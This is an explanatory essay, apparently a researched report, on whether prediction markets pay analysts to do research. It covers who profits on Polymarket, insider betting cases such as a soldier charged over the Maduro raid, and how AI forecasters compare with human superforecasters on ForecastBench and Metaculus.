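To make money by trading, an analyst needs an estimate closer to the truth than the market price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is a strike trades at 50 cents, and she puts the chance at 60%. If she buys until the price reaches 60 cents, she pays 55 cents per contract on average. She then earns an average of 1 cent per contract if the true chance is 56%, breaks even at 55%, and loses 3 cents at 52%.

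Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Kalshi, explain in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that this result depends on how the price responds to her trades. If the analyst can buy contracts without moving the 50-cent price, she profits on average even when the true chance is 52%, which is much closer to the market's estimate than to hers. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money. In one example, a market gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, a forecaster gives them 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecaster is slightly closer to the truth. But if she splits her money among the outcomes in proportion to her beliefs, a standard method called Kelly betting, she can expect to get back 72 cents of each dollar.

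Gu and colleagues derived a rule that turns better forecasts into profit when a market is busy enough. The rule sizes each bet by how far the forecaster's estimate is from the price. An analyst who wants to be paid for accuracy therefore also has to learn to size bets, a skill newsletter readers would not require of her.

Trading is concentrated in a small share of markets. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of 764,000 Polymarket events, found that 1% of them accounted for 64% of all trading. Of the 100 accounts that traded the largest sums, only three were among the 100 that traded on the most events. A question with little trading is therefore unlikely to attract the biggest traders.

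### Six uses for an analyst's time

Trading is only one of the things the analyst could do with her week.

| Use of her time | Who pays | What the public learns | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading | Traders who lose, and occasionally a sponsor | A better price, without the reasons | A small group makes most of the profits on Polymarket |
| Gathering better data | Traders in the largest markets; elsewhere governments, newspapers and employers | The data, if she publishes them | A French trader paid for his own surveys in 2024 and kept them secret until after the election |
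| Building models | Trading firms, forecasting companies and public agencies | A second probability to compare with the price, if she publishes it | The CDC's combined flu forecast beat Polymarket, and FiveThirtyEight beat the markets on House races |
| Explaining why odds moved | Readers and advertisers, and sometimes an exchange | What caused the change | Videos that cite odds have multiplied since mid-2024 |
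| Writing contract rules | The exchanges, out of their fees | What the price actually measures | Polymarket has issued more than 1,500 clarifications of its rules |
| Working on questions without a market | Employers, universities, foundations and readers | Forecasts and explanations that no price provides | 79 of the 131 political events on Adegbenro's list had no contract |

Trading profits can pay for the first three, but only on heavily traded questions, and traders have a reason to keep their data or models private. The public learns most from published data, explanations and work on neglected questions. Someone other than the losing traders has to pay for these, much as before prediction markets existed.

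Explaining the odds is the easiest thing for a commentator to do, but it doesn't always improve the coverage. The reporter CNBC employed to write about Kalshi markets, for example, might have been more useful covering the inflation figures themselves. A commentator who finds out why the price of a contract on a strike jumped overnight is more useful, but she has to do the same reporting she would have done without the market.

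Specialists could help to write contract rules. Before betting opened on a port strike, for example, someone who knows ports could specify whether a work-to-rule or a one-day walkout counts. Polymarket's staff say they are already busy making their rules clearer, which suggests there is enough work for them. But an exchange needs rules that settle without dispute, so it may not want to pay for the extra knowledge needed to make them match a reader's question.

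There is little evidence that analysts have moved to questions without a prediction market. The closest comparison is with European share analysts, who covered fewer companies in more detail after MiFID II made investors pay separately for research. Free market odds compete with analysts' forecasts, but they don't give anyone a new budget for analysis of questions that have no market.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

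Hanania thinks the people who profit from trading are mostly not those who do useful research, which suggests that trading does not draw analysts into it. He cites a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that the top 0.1% of traders on Polymarket made 67% of the profits. When the newspaper sorted traders by how often they traded, only the most active 0.1% made money on average. Hanania concludes that the winners are largely bots built to take advantage of everyone else.

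Readers of Hanania's post objected to that last step. One said that frequent trading is not necessarily automated, and that many of the largest winners on Polymarket's public rankings make their own decisions. The same reader said that bots have a clear advantage in short-term cryptocurrency contracts, but that those contracts do not represent the others. Another thought Hanania should have left out sport and cryptocurrency because they are not what prediction markets are for. Neither reader offered figures, but the first reader's objection to counting every busy account as a bot is sound.

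Other counts also show that profits are concentrated, but they differ on how much. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Akey and colleagues, Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) reports that about 40% of Polymarket users made money and that the top 0.1% took roughly half of all gains. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* reports that accounts outside the top winners had lost a combined $131 million since the start of 2025. If the winners had spent all of that on research, it would have paid for more than 400 of the newsletters in the earlier example for a year.

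People who trade often are not necessarily good at it. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks in May and June. The typical user made 46 trades and lost less than $2. Among the 11% who made at least 1,000 trades, the typical user lost about $140, while 33% lost over $1,000 and 27% gained over $1,000. Pew chose accounts that had recently traded on ten very busy events, and the World Cup overlapped with the study, so these results mostly describe people who bet on popular topics.

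Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, calls such statistics accurate but "meaningless", because they are normal for betting and for small investors who trade derivatives. In 2015, 1.3% of people who played daily fantasy sports took 91% of the profits. He has a point. The Polymarket study of 764,000 events found that the top 1% of accounts were responsible for 79% of the money that went into trading, close to the 76.5% of profits that went to the top 1% of profitable users in Akey and colleagues' data. The two studies ranked accounts differently, but if a few people placed most of the money, a few people would take most of the profits even by luck.

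Knowing what the winners do is more useful for judging the sixth premise. Akey and colleagues found that winners tended to post offers and wait, while losers tended to accept whatever price was available. Posting offers can take research, because better-informed people will accept the worst offers of a trader who misjudges the odds. It can also take only patience, as with the Kalshi traders who profit by selling to people who overpay for "yes". Traders who did well in one month did only modestly better than others in the next, and Akey and colleagues suspect that even this may reflect which accounts the researchers could follow rather than skill. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) lists expertise, better information, riskless trades between mismatched prices, and luck as possible sources of a good record.

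A minority of traders seem to make prices more accurate. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors attributed most of this effect to about 3% of Polymarket accounts. In a passage that Vincent quotes, they wrote that the majority "does not produce accuracy; rather, it funds it". So some of the money reaches informed traders, but it is still unclear how much of it pays for new research and how much for speed or patience.

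### The value of knowing a little earlier

Research that earns a trading profit may be worth little to anyone else. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is learning early what everyone will eventually find out, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a property of a material. Event contracts are mostly about foreknowledge, because an exchange can settle a contract only if the answer becomes public.

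Hirshleifer imagined a community whose only good is corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims that each pay one unit of next year's corn in only one of the two cases, much like event contracts. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-year claim costs 0.5.

If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, he can sell his 80 bad-year claims for 40 units and use them to buy 133 more good-year claims. He will have 333 units next year instead of 200, and the extra 133 will come from his neighbours. If everyone learns the news at once, nobody wants the bad-year claims, so their price falls to zero and everyone still ends up with 200 units. One person would therefore pay a lot to learn the news secretly, but the community as a whole should pay nothing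 for it.

Public news can make everyone better off if people can act on it. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn today to get 2.5 more next year, either in a good year or in a bad one, but not both. At the original prices, 2.5 bad-year units are worth 1.25 today and 2.5 good-year units are worth 0.75, so everyone prepares for a bad year. Even someone who secretly knows the year will be good does this, because he can sell the bad-year corn before anyone finds out. If the news is public, everyone prepares for a good year and has 202.5 units instead of 200. That is a gain of 2.5 units each, while the secret was worth 137.5 to the person who had it. Hirshleifer concluded that people have too much incentive to look for private foreknowledge.

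Defenders of prediction markets can reply that prices are public, so trading on private information also spreads it. Hirshleifer's model partly supports them. He noted that once a speculator has bought, he benefits from publicising what he knows, and that this helps when other people can still change their plans. The trader who bet against JPMorgan beating its earnings forecast did this by telling other users why the forecast was out of date.

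How much others gain from a trader's information depends on how much notice they get. Suppose a strike contract trades at 15 cents, a price low enough that a shipping firm has left its ships on course, and a trader learns that the union has secretly decided to strike. If she can buy 10,000 contracts at about 15 cents, she makes $8,500 whether she learns this a week or an hour before the announcement. But the firm needs two days to send its ships to another port. If the rising price gives it a week's notice, it spends $200,000 diverting them and avoids a $1 million loss, but if it gets only an hour's notice, it saves nothing.

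Some prediction markets have given people information early enough to act on. Someone with business in the Gulf could have used a market's 58% chance of an American strike on Iran in June 2025, and an electricity company can use a better temperature forecast the day before. But hardly anyone has plans that depend on learning the Nobel Peace Prize winner twelve hours early or knowing Bitcoin's price five minutes ahead. Since most trading is on sport, cryptocurrency and elections, much of the effort it attracts probably goes into knowledge that others can't use.

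This criticism does not apply to Hanson's neutrino example, which is about discovery. Nobody would learn the particle's mass without an experiment, so the money pays for knowledge that would not otherwise exist. By this reasoning, an analyst's time would be better spent on a subsidised market on a scientific question than on a busy market on next month's inflation figure, which the government will publish anyway.

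### A price without its reasons

An analyst who publishes her research gives readers evidence they can check, correct and reuse. If she trades on it instead, she contributes only a change in the price. She has to keep quiet while she is still buying, and if her method would work again, she has a reason to keep it secret after the market settles.

Vincent finds this troubling when the question is public policy. If a contract on a ballot measure passing trades at 70 cents, he asks, do the people on one side know something that voters don't, and why isn't it already public? Reporters also seek out private knowledge, but they publish it with its sources and claims, while a bet depends on the other side not knowing it. Hanson would answer that newspaper readers have to pay for information while a market price is free to everyone, but the price does not help a voter decide whether the measure is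 a good idea.

Betting has an advantage for people without a reputation. Hirshleifer observed that it is hard to sell foreknowledge directly, because anyone could claim to have it. A dockworker who knows how his colleagues will vote can't easily persuade a newsletter to pay him, but he can buy contracts without persuading anybody. An established analyst can sell her opinion on her reputation, so markets are more likely to draw out new knowledge from outsiders than to improve what established analysts publish.

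### The soldier and the raid

Some people have valuable knowledge without doing any research. In April 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army master sergeant (*U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*). Prosecutors allege that he used classified information about the timing of the raid on Nicolás Maduro to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. They say he had helped plan the raid and staked $33,934 (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December (ABC News, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*, 2026).

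The case was the first in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, filed insider-trading charges over event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026).

The usual defence of early prices is that an early warning helps other people plan, but the people with most to gain from a warning of this raid were Maduro's guards. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) argues that if speculators can spot and copy insiders' bets, foreign armies can spot them too. It examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. A suspicious betting pattern does not prove that someone had secret information, since a few people will win several long shots by luck.

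Hanson wants the law to treat bets on secrets like leaks to reporters. In his Cato Institute interview, he accepted that organisations have a legitimate interest in keeping some secrets, but argued that if Congress wants to stop officials from trading because they might reveal secrets, it should also stop them from talking to reporters. His host, Ryan Bourne, raised the objection that a price can be more precise than a leak, and an army could watch it and react. Editors also sometimes hold back details that would endanger soldiers, whereas a bet affects the price as soon as someone makes it.

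Insiders can also change what happens. Bourne described a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 by betting on the contents of Trump's speeches, which he had seen in advance. An operator could also add a word to a speech and bet on it. Hanson agreed that rewarding people for information also rewards them for creating it, but said the same is true of news and academia. He thinks people notice the problem more with markets because markets are better at turning money into effort. That is a reason to be more careful about which events markets cover.

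Insider betting also makes honest research less profitable. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a strike at 60%, but there is a one-in-five chance that the person selling to her is a union official who knows the strike won't happen. A contract that pays $1 if there is a strike is then worth only 48 cents to her (0.8 × 0.6), so she would not buy at 50 cents. Hanson compares such markets to poker, where a player who can't spot the fool at the table should leave. He thinks this is acceptable because prices would be more accurate, even though fewer people would play. It is more of a problem for the sixth premise, since those who leave would include analysts working from public evidence.

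Insiders do not seem to take most of the money. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts on Polymarket and judged that insider trading was unlikely to explain those accounts' results.

### Experts inside companies

Managers who run an internal market want employees with inside knowledge to trade in it. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and a company they called Firm X ran for their employees. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the companies' experts, with an average squared error as much as a quarter lower. Google's employees were too optimistic about the company, but such errors generally shrank over time as experienced traders bet against them.

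These employees kept their ordinary jobs and salaries, so the market collected what they had learned at work without having to pay for it. An engineer who knows that a project is late can reveal this with a few trades. The company's forecasters could then spend less time on the headline number and more on what to do about it, which is the shift predicted in the sixth premise. But the evidence is about forecast accuracy and doesn't show that anyone's working day changed. Hanson says that some cryptocurrency firms now use markets to decide on budgets and leaders, and those firms would be a better place to look for such changes.

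### Drawing epidemiologists into betting

Dudley and Magdaleno found that Polymarket forecast flu and measles badly, and they worry about what improving its forecasts would require. The markets would need traders who understand epidemics, the same people best placed to improve disease surveillance. Health agencies would also give betting companies a formal role that would be hard to undo, and would encourage wagers on human suffering. They do not think these drawbacks rule the idea out, but they see little reason to accept them when better forecasts already exist.

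The markets are currently too small to attract many epidemiologists. If uninformed traders lost 5% of the $15,000 to $25,000 staked in an average week, all the experts who traded would share $750 to $1,250. The worry would become serious only if someone paid to make these markets much larger, and that money might do more good in a health agency.

Epidemiologists can contribute forecasts without leaving their jobs. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) gives an example from Hypermind, the forecasting company Servan-Schreiber runs. About a year before Covid-19 appeared, Hypermind ran a contest for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some 500 public-health professionals from 88 countries joined the company's best forecasters to predict the size of disease outbreaks, for total prizes of a few thousand dollars. The project's leader later told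 Congress that the group typically called outcomes about three weeks ahead. The organisers combined participants' estimates, so no one had to lose money for someone else to be rewarded.

### Adding prestige to money

Servan-Schreiber argues more generally that prediction markets don't need real money. In 2003 he, the economist Justin Wolfers and the computer scientist David Pennock compared his play-money exchange with TradeSports, a real-money one, over more than 200 American football games. In a contest with 1,947 individual forecasters, the play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth. He also compared Hypermind's play-money odds with those on PredictIt and the British exchange Betfair during 2016 and 2017, and found Hypermind's odds 16% and 17% more accurate on average. That comparison covered only four political events, including Brexit and Donald Trump's election,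 and he makes his living from such markets. The football result is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the two markets were about equally accurate.

Play money is probably enough when people already know the answer or enjoy working it out, as football fans do, but it would not pay for a $30,000 poll. That people worked for recognition is relevant to analysts because a sponsor can offer recognition for any question, including one that gamblers would ignore.

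Hanania wants to reward forecasters with both money and prestige. He proposes that Polymarket work with a respected news organisation or charity, or fund a university forecasting centre led by someone like Hanson or Tetlock, to test how well different ideologies predict events. He imagines something like Metaculus, where people forecast for points and reputation, but with real money. He expects it would need a heavy subsidy. The money would make forecasting worth an analyst's time, and the prestige would draw her to questions about growth or crime that attract few gamblers.

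He acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the best forecasters may already be running hedge funds, where their skill earns far more than any prize. He compares the top performers on Metaculus to the best player in a recreational softball league. If he is right, a contest that attracted the best forecasters might take them away from work that is worth more to society, although Hirshleifer's argument suggests that some of what a hedge fund earns comes from knowing things slightly earlier than others.

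One of Hanania's readers argued that anyone very good at forecasting could already make millions on the exchanges, and that pundits don't because popularity takes a different skill. This underestimates how much capital and trading volume it takes to earn millions, but it does suggest who would enter Hanania's contest. Tetlock thought a famous columnist would have more to lose than to gain from a public test of accuracy, whereas a junior analyst, a retired official or a dockworker with a good record could build a reputation. Such a contest would probably change who gets heard as an expert more than how established commentators spend their time.

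## How AI forecasters change the comparison

Some computer programs now rank among the best forecasters in open contests. In the 2025 contest that Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, ran with the forecasting site Metaculus, bots came 9th and 11th out of 2,975 mostly human entrants, according to the blog's *Open Thread 419*. Alexander and the Asterisk audit both predict that people will get most of their forecasts from AI systems, which would make prediction markets and human experts less necessary.

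### The case for asking a chatbot

A furniture importer who uses the port can ask a chatbot how likely a strike is, what the two sides of the labour dispute want, whether a strike would delay the container she expects in October, and what would change if the minister mediated. A prediction market could answer the first question if an exchange had listed it. The chatbot will try to answer all four, without needing traders or settlement rules.

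An article in Asterisk argues that chatbots already serve every useful purpose that prediction markets do. People ask them about the risks in a business plan, whether new tariffs will survive in court, or whether Elon Musk will keep his latest promise about space flight. The answers contain forecasts even when they don't include a number. The author bets that anyone who looks up a topic on Polymarket and then asks the chatbot Claude will prefer Claude's answer, "even if it is less accurate".

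Alexander tried a more careful kind of system and described it in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). An "AI superforecaster" is usually a leading AI model inside a program that takes it through a long research process. He asked the one made by FutureSearch, the Asterisk author's company, for the probability that a new philanthropic project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that the project does not expect to sell anything for at least five years. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. The outcome will not be known until 2040, but a team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

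A user who wants to know what a decision would cause can also ask an AI forecaster to estimate only that, whereas traders in a conditional market bet on whatever tends to accompany the decision. FutureSearch added this feature after reading a draft of Alexander's article. The port minister could use it to estimate the probability of a strike with and without mediation. But she will see the result of only the option she chooses, so nobody can score the other estimate.

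Chatbots are therefore a closer substitute for commentary than market odds are. Newsletter readers who see market odds may still want an explanation, and a chatbot can provide both. Readers who want status or support for their own side may not change their habits. Alexander is pessimistic about these readers because every day he sees clever people post claims that a chatbot would have quickly refuted.

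### Parity on ForecastBench

The main comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and described in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Each round has 500 questions, half generated from data series such as share prices and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems have answered later rounds, so FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

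In October 2025 the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, so FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. According to the version of the report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Silver guessed it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two. In spring 2026 FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave more detailed projections.

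| Milestone | Projected in spring 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parity on data questions | June 2026 | AI systems matched the superforecasters in May |
| Parity on market questions | August 2026 | A system from the company Cassi AI overtook them on 29 June |
| Parity overall | November 2026 | By mid-July, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them |

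AI therefore caught up slightly ahead of schedule, and Cowen's prediction was much closer than Silver's. Even the superforecasters expected it to take longer. Their median forecast in an FRI survey published in February 2026 was that AI would beat ForecastBench's human score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Forecasters can be statistically indistinguishable without being equally accurate. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much. It also warns that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

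Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they forecast better in teams. A reader of FRI's October report complained instead that the comparison was unfair to the AI, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. That objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

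### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same new questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of them. The bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions and compared their combined forecasts with the Pros'.

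On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the bots gave that outcome 50% and the Pros gave it 60%, the bots score about −18.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
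| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), published on 1 December, the Pros' lead was so small that luck could easily explain it (*p* = 0.935). In spring, the margin of error on the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so they may have been slightly ahead or still clearly behind.

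The best individual people are still ahead of the best individual bots, but by less than before. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In spring, the bots did relatively well on the 21 questions with a numerical answer and worse on the 63 yes-or-no questions, though both samples were small.

These results persuaded some sceptics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He is a superforecaster who now works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the technology, but the scores support him. He credits AI's speed more than its judgement. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week, such as reading the Ethiopian election board's results in Amharic.

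Most people do not use the bots that did this well. Metaculus also enters popular AI models with a standard prompt and a news search, and in spring none of them finished in the top ten. Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are 9 to 12 months behind specialised systems. The importer who asks a chatbot about the port therefore gets a worse forecast than the table suggests.

It is also unclear whether AI forecasts will get much better. Alexander cites the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance decides much of what trained people fail to predict. Results so far fit their prediction, but they would also fit if AI were steadily improving and about to surpass trained people.

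### How much of the skill is the market's

An AI system can score well on ForecastBench by repeating the market price. For each market question, forecasters see the price from ten days before their answers are due. FRI runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without this price. Dominus compared the results on FRI's index, where higher scores are better and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

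| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline AI models without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copying the market price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (who also saw the price) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%. When given the price, they scored worse than if they had just copied it.

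Dominus then tested 527 entries, including many from outside teams, against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The market was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and no entry was significantly more accurate than the market after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh on the forecasters, because the price on the due date was ten days newer than the one they saw. But three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying the older price. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. Each would pass a significance test without the correction, which is fair to use here because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

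Researchers can also test a forecaster's skill by combining the forecast with the market price and measuring the improvement over the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) applied this test to 370,972 AI forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Adding an AI model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, but this figure comes from a single round. Outside teams' systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more than plain models, but the evidence was fragile.

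AI forecasts of interest rates also depend on markets. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, in which the system did about as well as the market. According to the system's explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on trackers of market odds. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

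Backtests have a different leakage problem. Researchers ask an AI system to "forecast" past events, and its training data or a web search may contain the results. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, is skeptical of papers that claim AI beats superforecasters in backtests. Tests can also be unfair to AI, since a model without web access has no information about events after its training ended. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares each model with the market price on the last day covered by the model's training data.

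None of this matters much to the importer, who gets the market's accuracy and an explanation whether or not the chatbot looked up the odds. But it weakens the claim that AI will make markets unnecessary, because many of today's AI forecasters would become much less accurate if the markets closed.

### Cheap research for small markets

Some AI forecasters also trade. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, though people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. The founder said he could not do it again, because his system had taken the easiest profits and rivals were competing for the rest. Automated trading is probably already a large part of the business. In Kalshi's election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that 0.2% of users made more than 5,000 trades each and accounted for 78.7%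 of the volume. People who trade that much either watch prices continuously or use algorithms.

AI could also make small markets worth researching. At $8 a forecast, the roughly $490 available for research on each House district in 2024 would buy 61 AI forecasts. In the earlier example from Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cutting the cost of research by 90% reduces what prices miss from 11% to about 1%. Alexander expects hundreds of AI agents to bet on every question, including those ordinary users submit. Free Systems wants exchanges to encourage AI trading in politically important markets, which often have too few traders.

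But $490 would still not pay for a poll. AI lowers the cost of analysing published information much more than the cost of collecting new information. Automated trading may even discourage people from collecting it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Weller, which found that algorithmic trading can lead investors to gather less information about companies, so share prices reflect less of it. One likely reason is that fast programs detect when someone with new information starts buying and buy too, which raises the price before she has finished.

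### Many traders with one model

A crowd of AI traders may also be less varied than it looks. Averaging forecasts works best when forecasters make different mistakes that cancel out, but copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this in small simulated markets where ten copies of one model traded on two-answer quiz questions.

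The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always went wrong together. The number of independent forecasters that *N* traders are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies cannot raise this above 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4, and in the experiment forty copies did no better than five. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy on its own.

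Much of the similarity came from the training stage in which developers adjust a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which made ten traders equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

These were small models answering trick questions about common misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Real bots search for different evidence, so their errors may be less alike. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, so combining them may have helped a little. Adding weaker bots did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

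AI traders can combine information that is split among them, at least in simple cases. In each of 1,772 markets, Galanis gave three AI agents separate clues about a yes-or-no question and let them trade. In the two easiest versions, the typical market price implied a probability near 100% for the right answer. That probability fell to 73% in a harder version and 50% in the hardest, where agents had to reason through several layers of what the others knew. Newer models did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest, a kind of puzzle that people also struggle with.

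The main danger for prices is therefore that traders will start with the same clues. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that everyone can end up worse off by sharing one algorithm, even if it is better than anything they would have used alone. If most traders in the strike market asked the same model, and it relied on the same three articles each time, a heavily traded price could reflect little more than those articles.

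### The work that remains for experts

If cheap AI research makes small markets accurate, specialists will have little reason to read published documents and turn them into a probability, but someone will still have to produce those documents. A reporter who learns that the port's pension fund is short of money, or a pollster who asks dockworkers how they will vote, adds information that no AI system can find by searching. Exchanges will also need people to establish what happened, and readers will need people to decide which questions are worth asking. Reporting may also be hard to fund, because a reporter whose article is summarised by a chatbot may lose the subscribers who paid for it.

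If AI traders come to rely on a few similar models, an expert whose judgement differs from the models' becomes more valuable, provided she is sometimes right when they are wrong. A port specialist might know, for reasons nobody has written down, that a particular union rarely carries out its threats. She could sell that judgement to a shipping firm or profit from it by trading. Her forecasts would be most useful if she made them before looking at the AI's answer or the market price.

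Shipping firms and ministers will also want someone to take responsibility for the advice they get. An AI system can help with much of the advice. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that, and that AI could answer those questions at a price most of them can afford.

### Answers with nothing at stake

Unlike a trader, a chatbot loses no money when it is wrong. Asterisk makes a good case that readers would prefer the chatbot even if it were less accurate, but that preference could leave them with worse forecasts. Tetlock's hedgehogs also sounded convincing and forecast badly. The AI traders in Begin and colleagues' experiment usually stated 90–100% confidence in their answers, although they were right only about 70% of the time. An importer reading a clear, well-organised explanation of the port dispute could not easily detect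 such overconfidence.

AI forecasters are still easier to check than pundits. Metaculus can give a bot hundreds of questions a season and publish its scores, which few pundits would agree to. But these scores measure how well particular systems answer precise questions whose outcomes become known. They are much weaker evidence of how well an ordinary chatbot answers vague questions, and nobody records or scores those answers.

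Users may also worry about whose interests an answer serves. Alexander points out that a company or government could bias an AI system, or its training data could bias it by accident. He thinks this gives prediction markets a lasting purpose. If two AI systems disagree about whether JD Vance would be a good president, people can let them bet against each other and trust the one that wins. The market price also wouldn't belong to any single AI company. In January, Astral Codex Ten had suggested that real-money markets could "wither away" once AI superforecasters existed, and that bots could trade with play money for pennies.

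According to an article in Asterisk, markets are useful in a different way because everyone can see the same number. A conversation with a chatbot is private, but a price on the news can change what a whole office or government department takes for granted.

AI forecasters have almost no track record on distant or unusual questions. Alexander asked two of them for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems do well. He may be right, since specialists in AI have sometimes forecast its progress better than superforecasters. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views, just after predicting that other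 people would be too stubborn to trust them.
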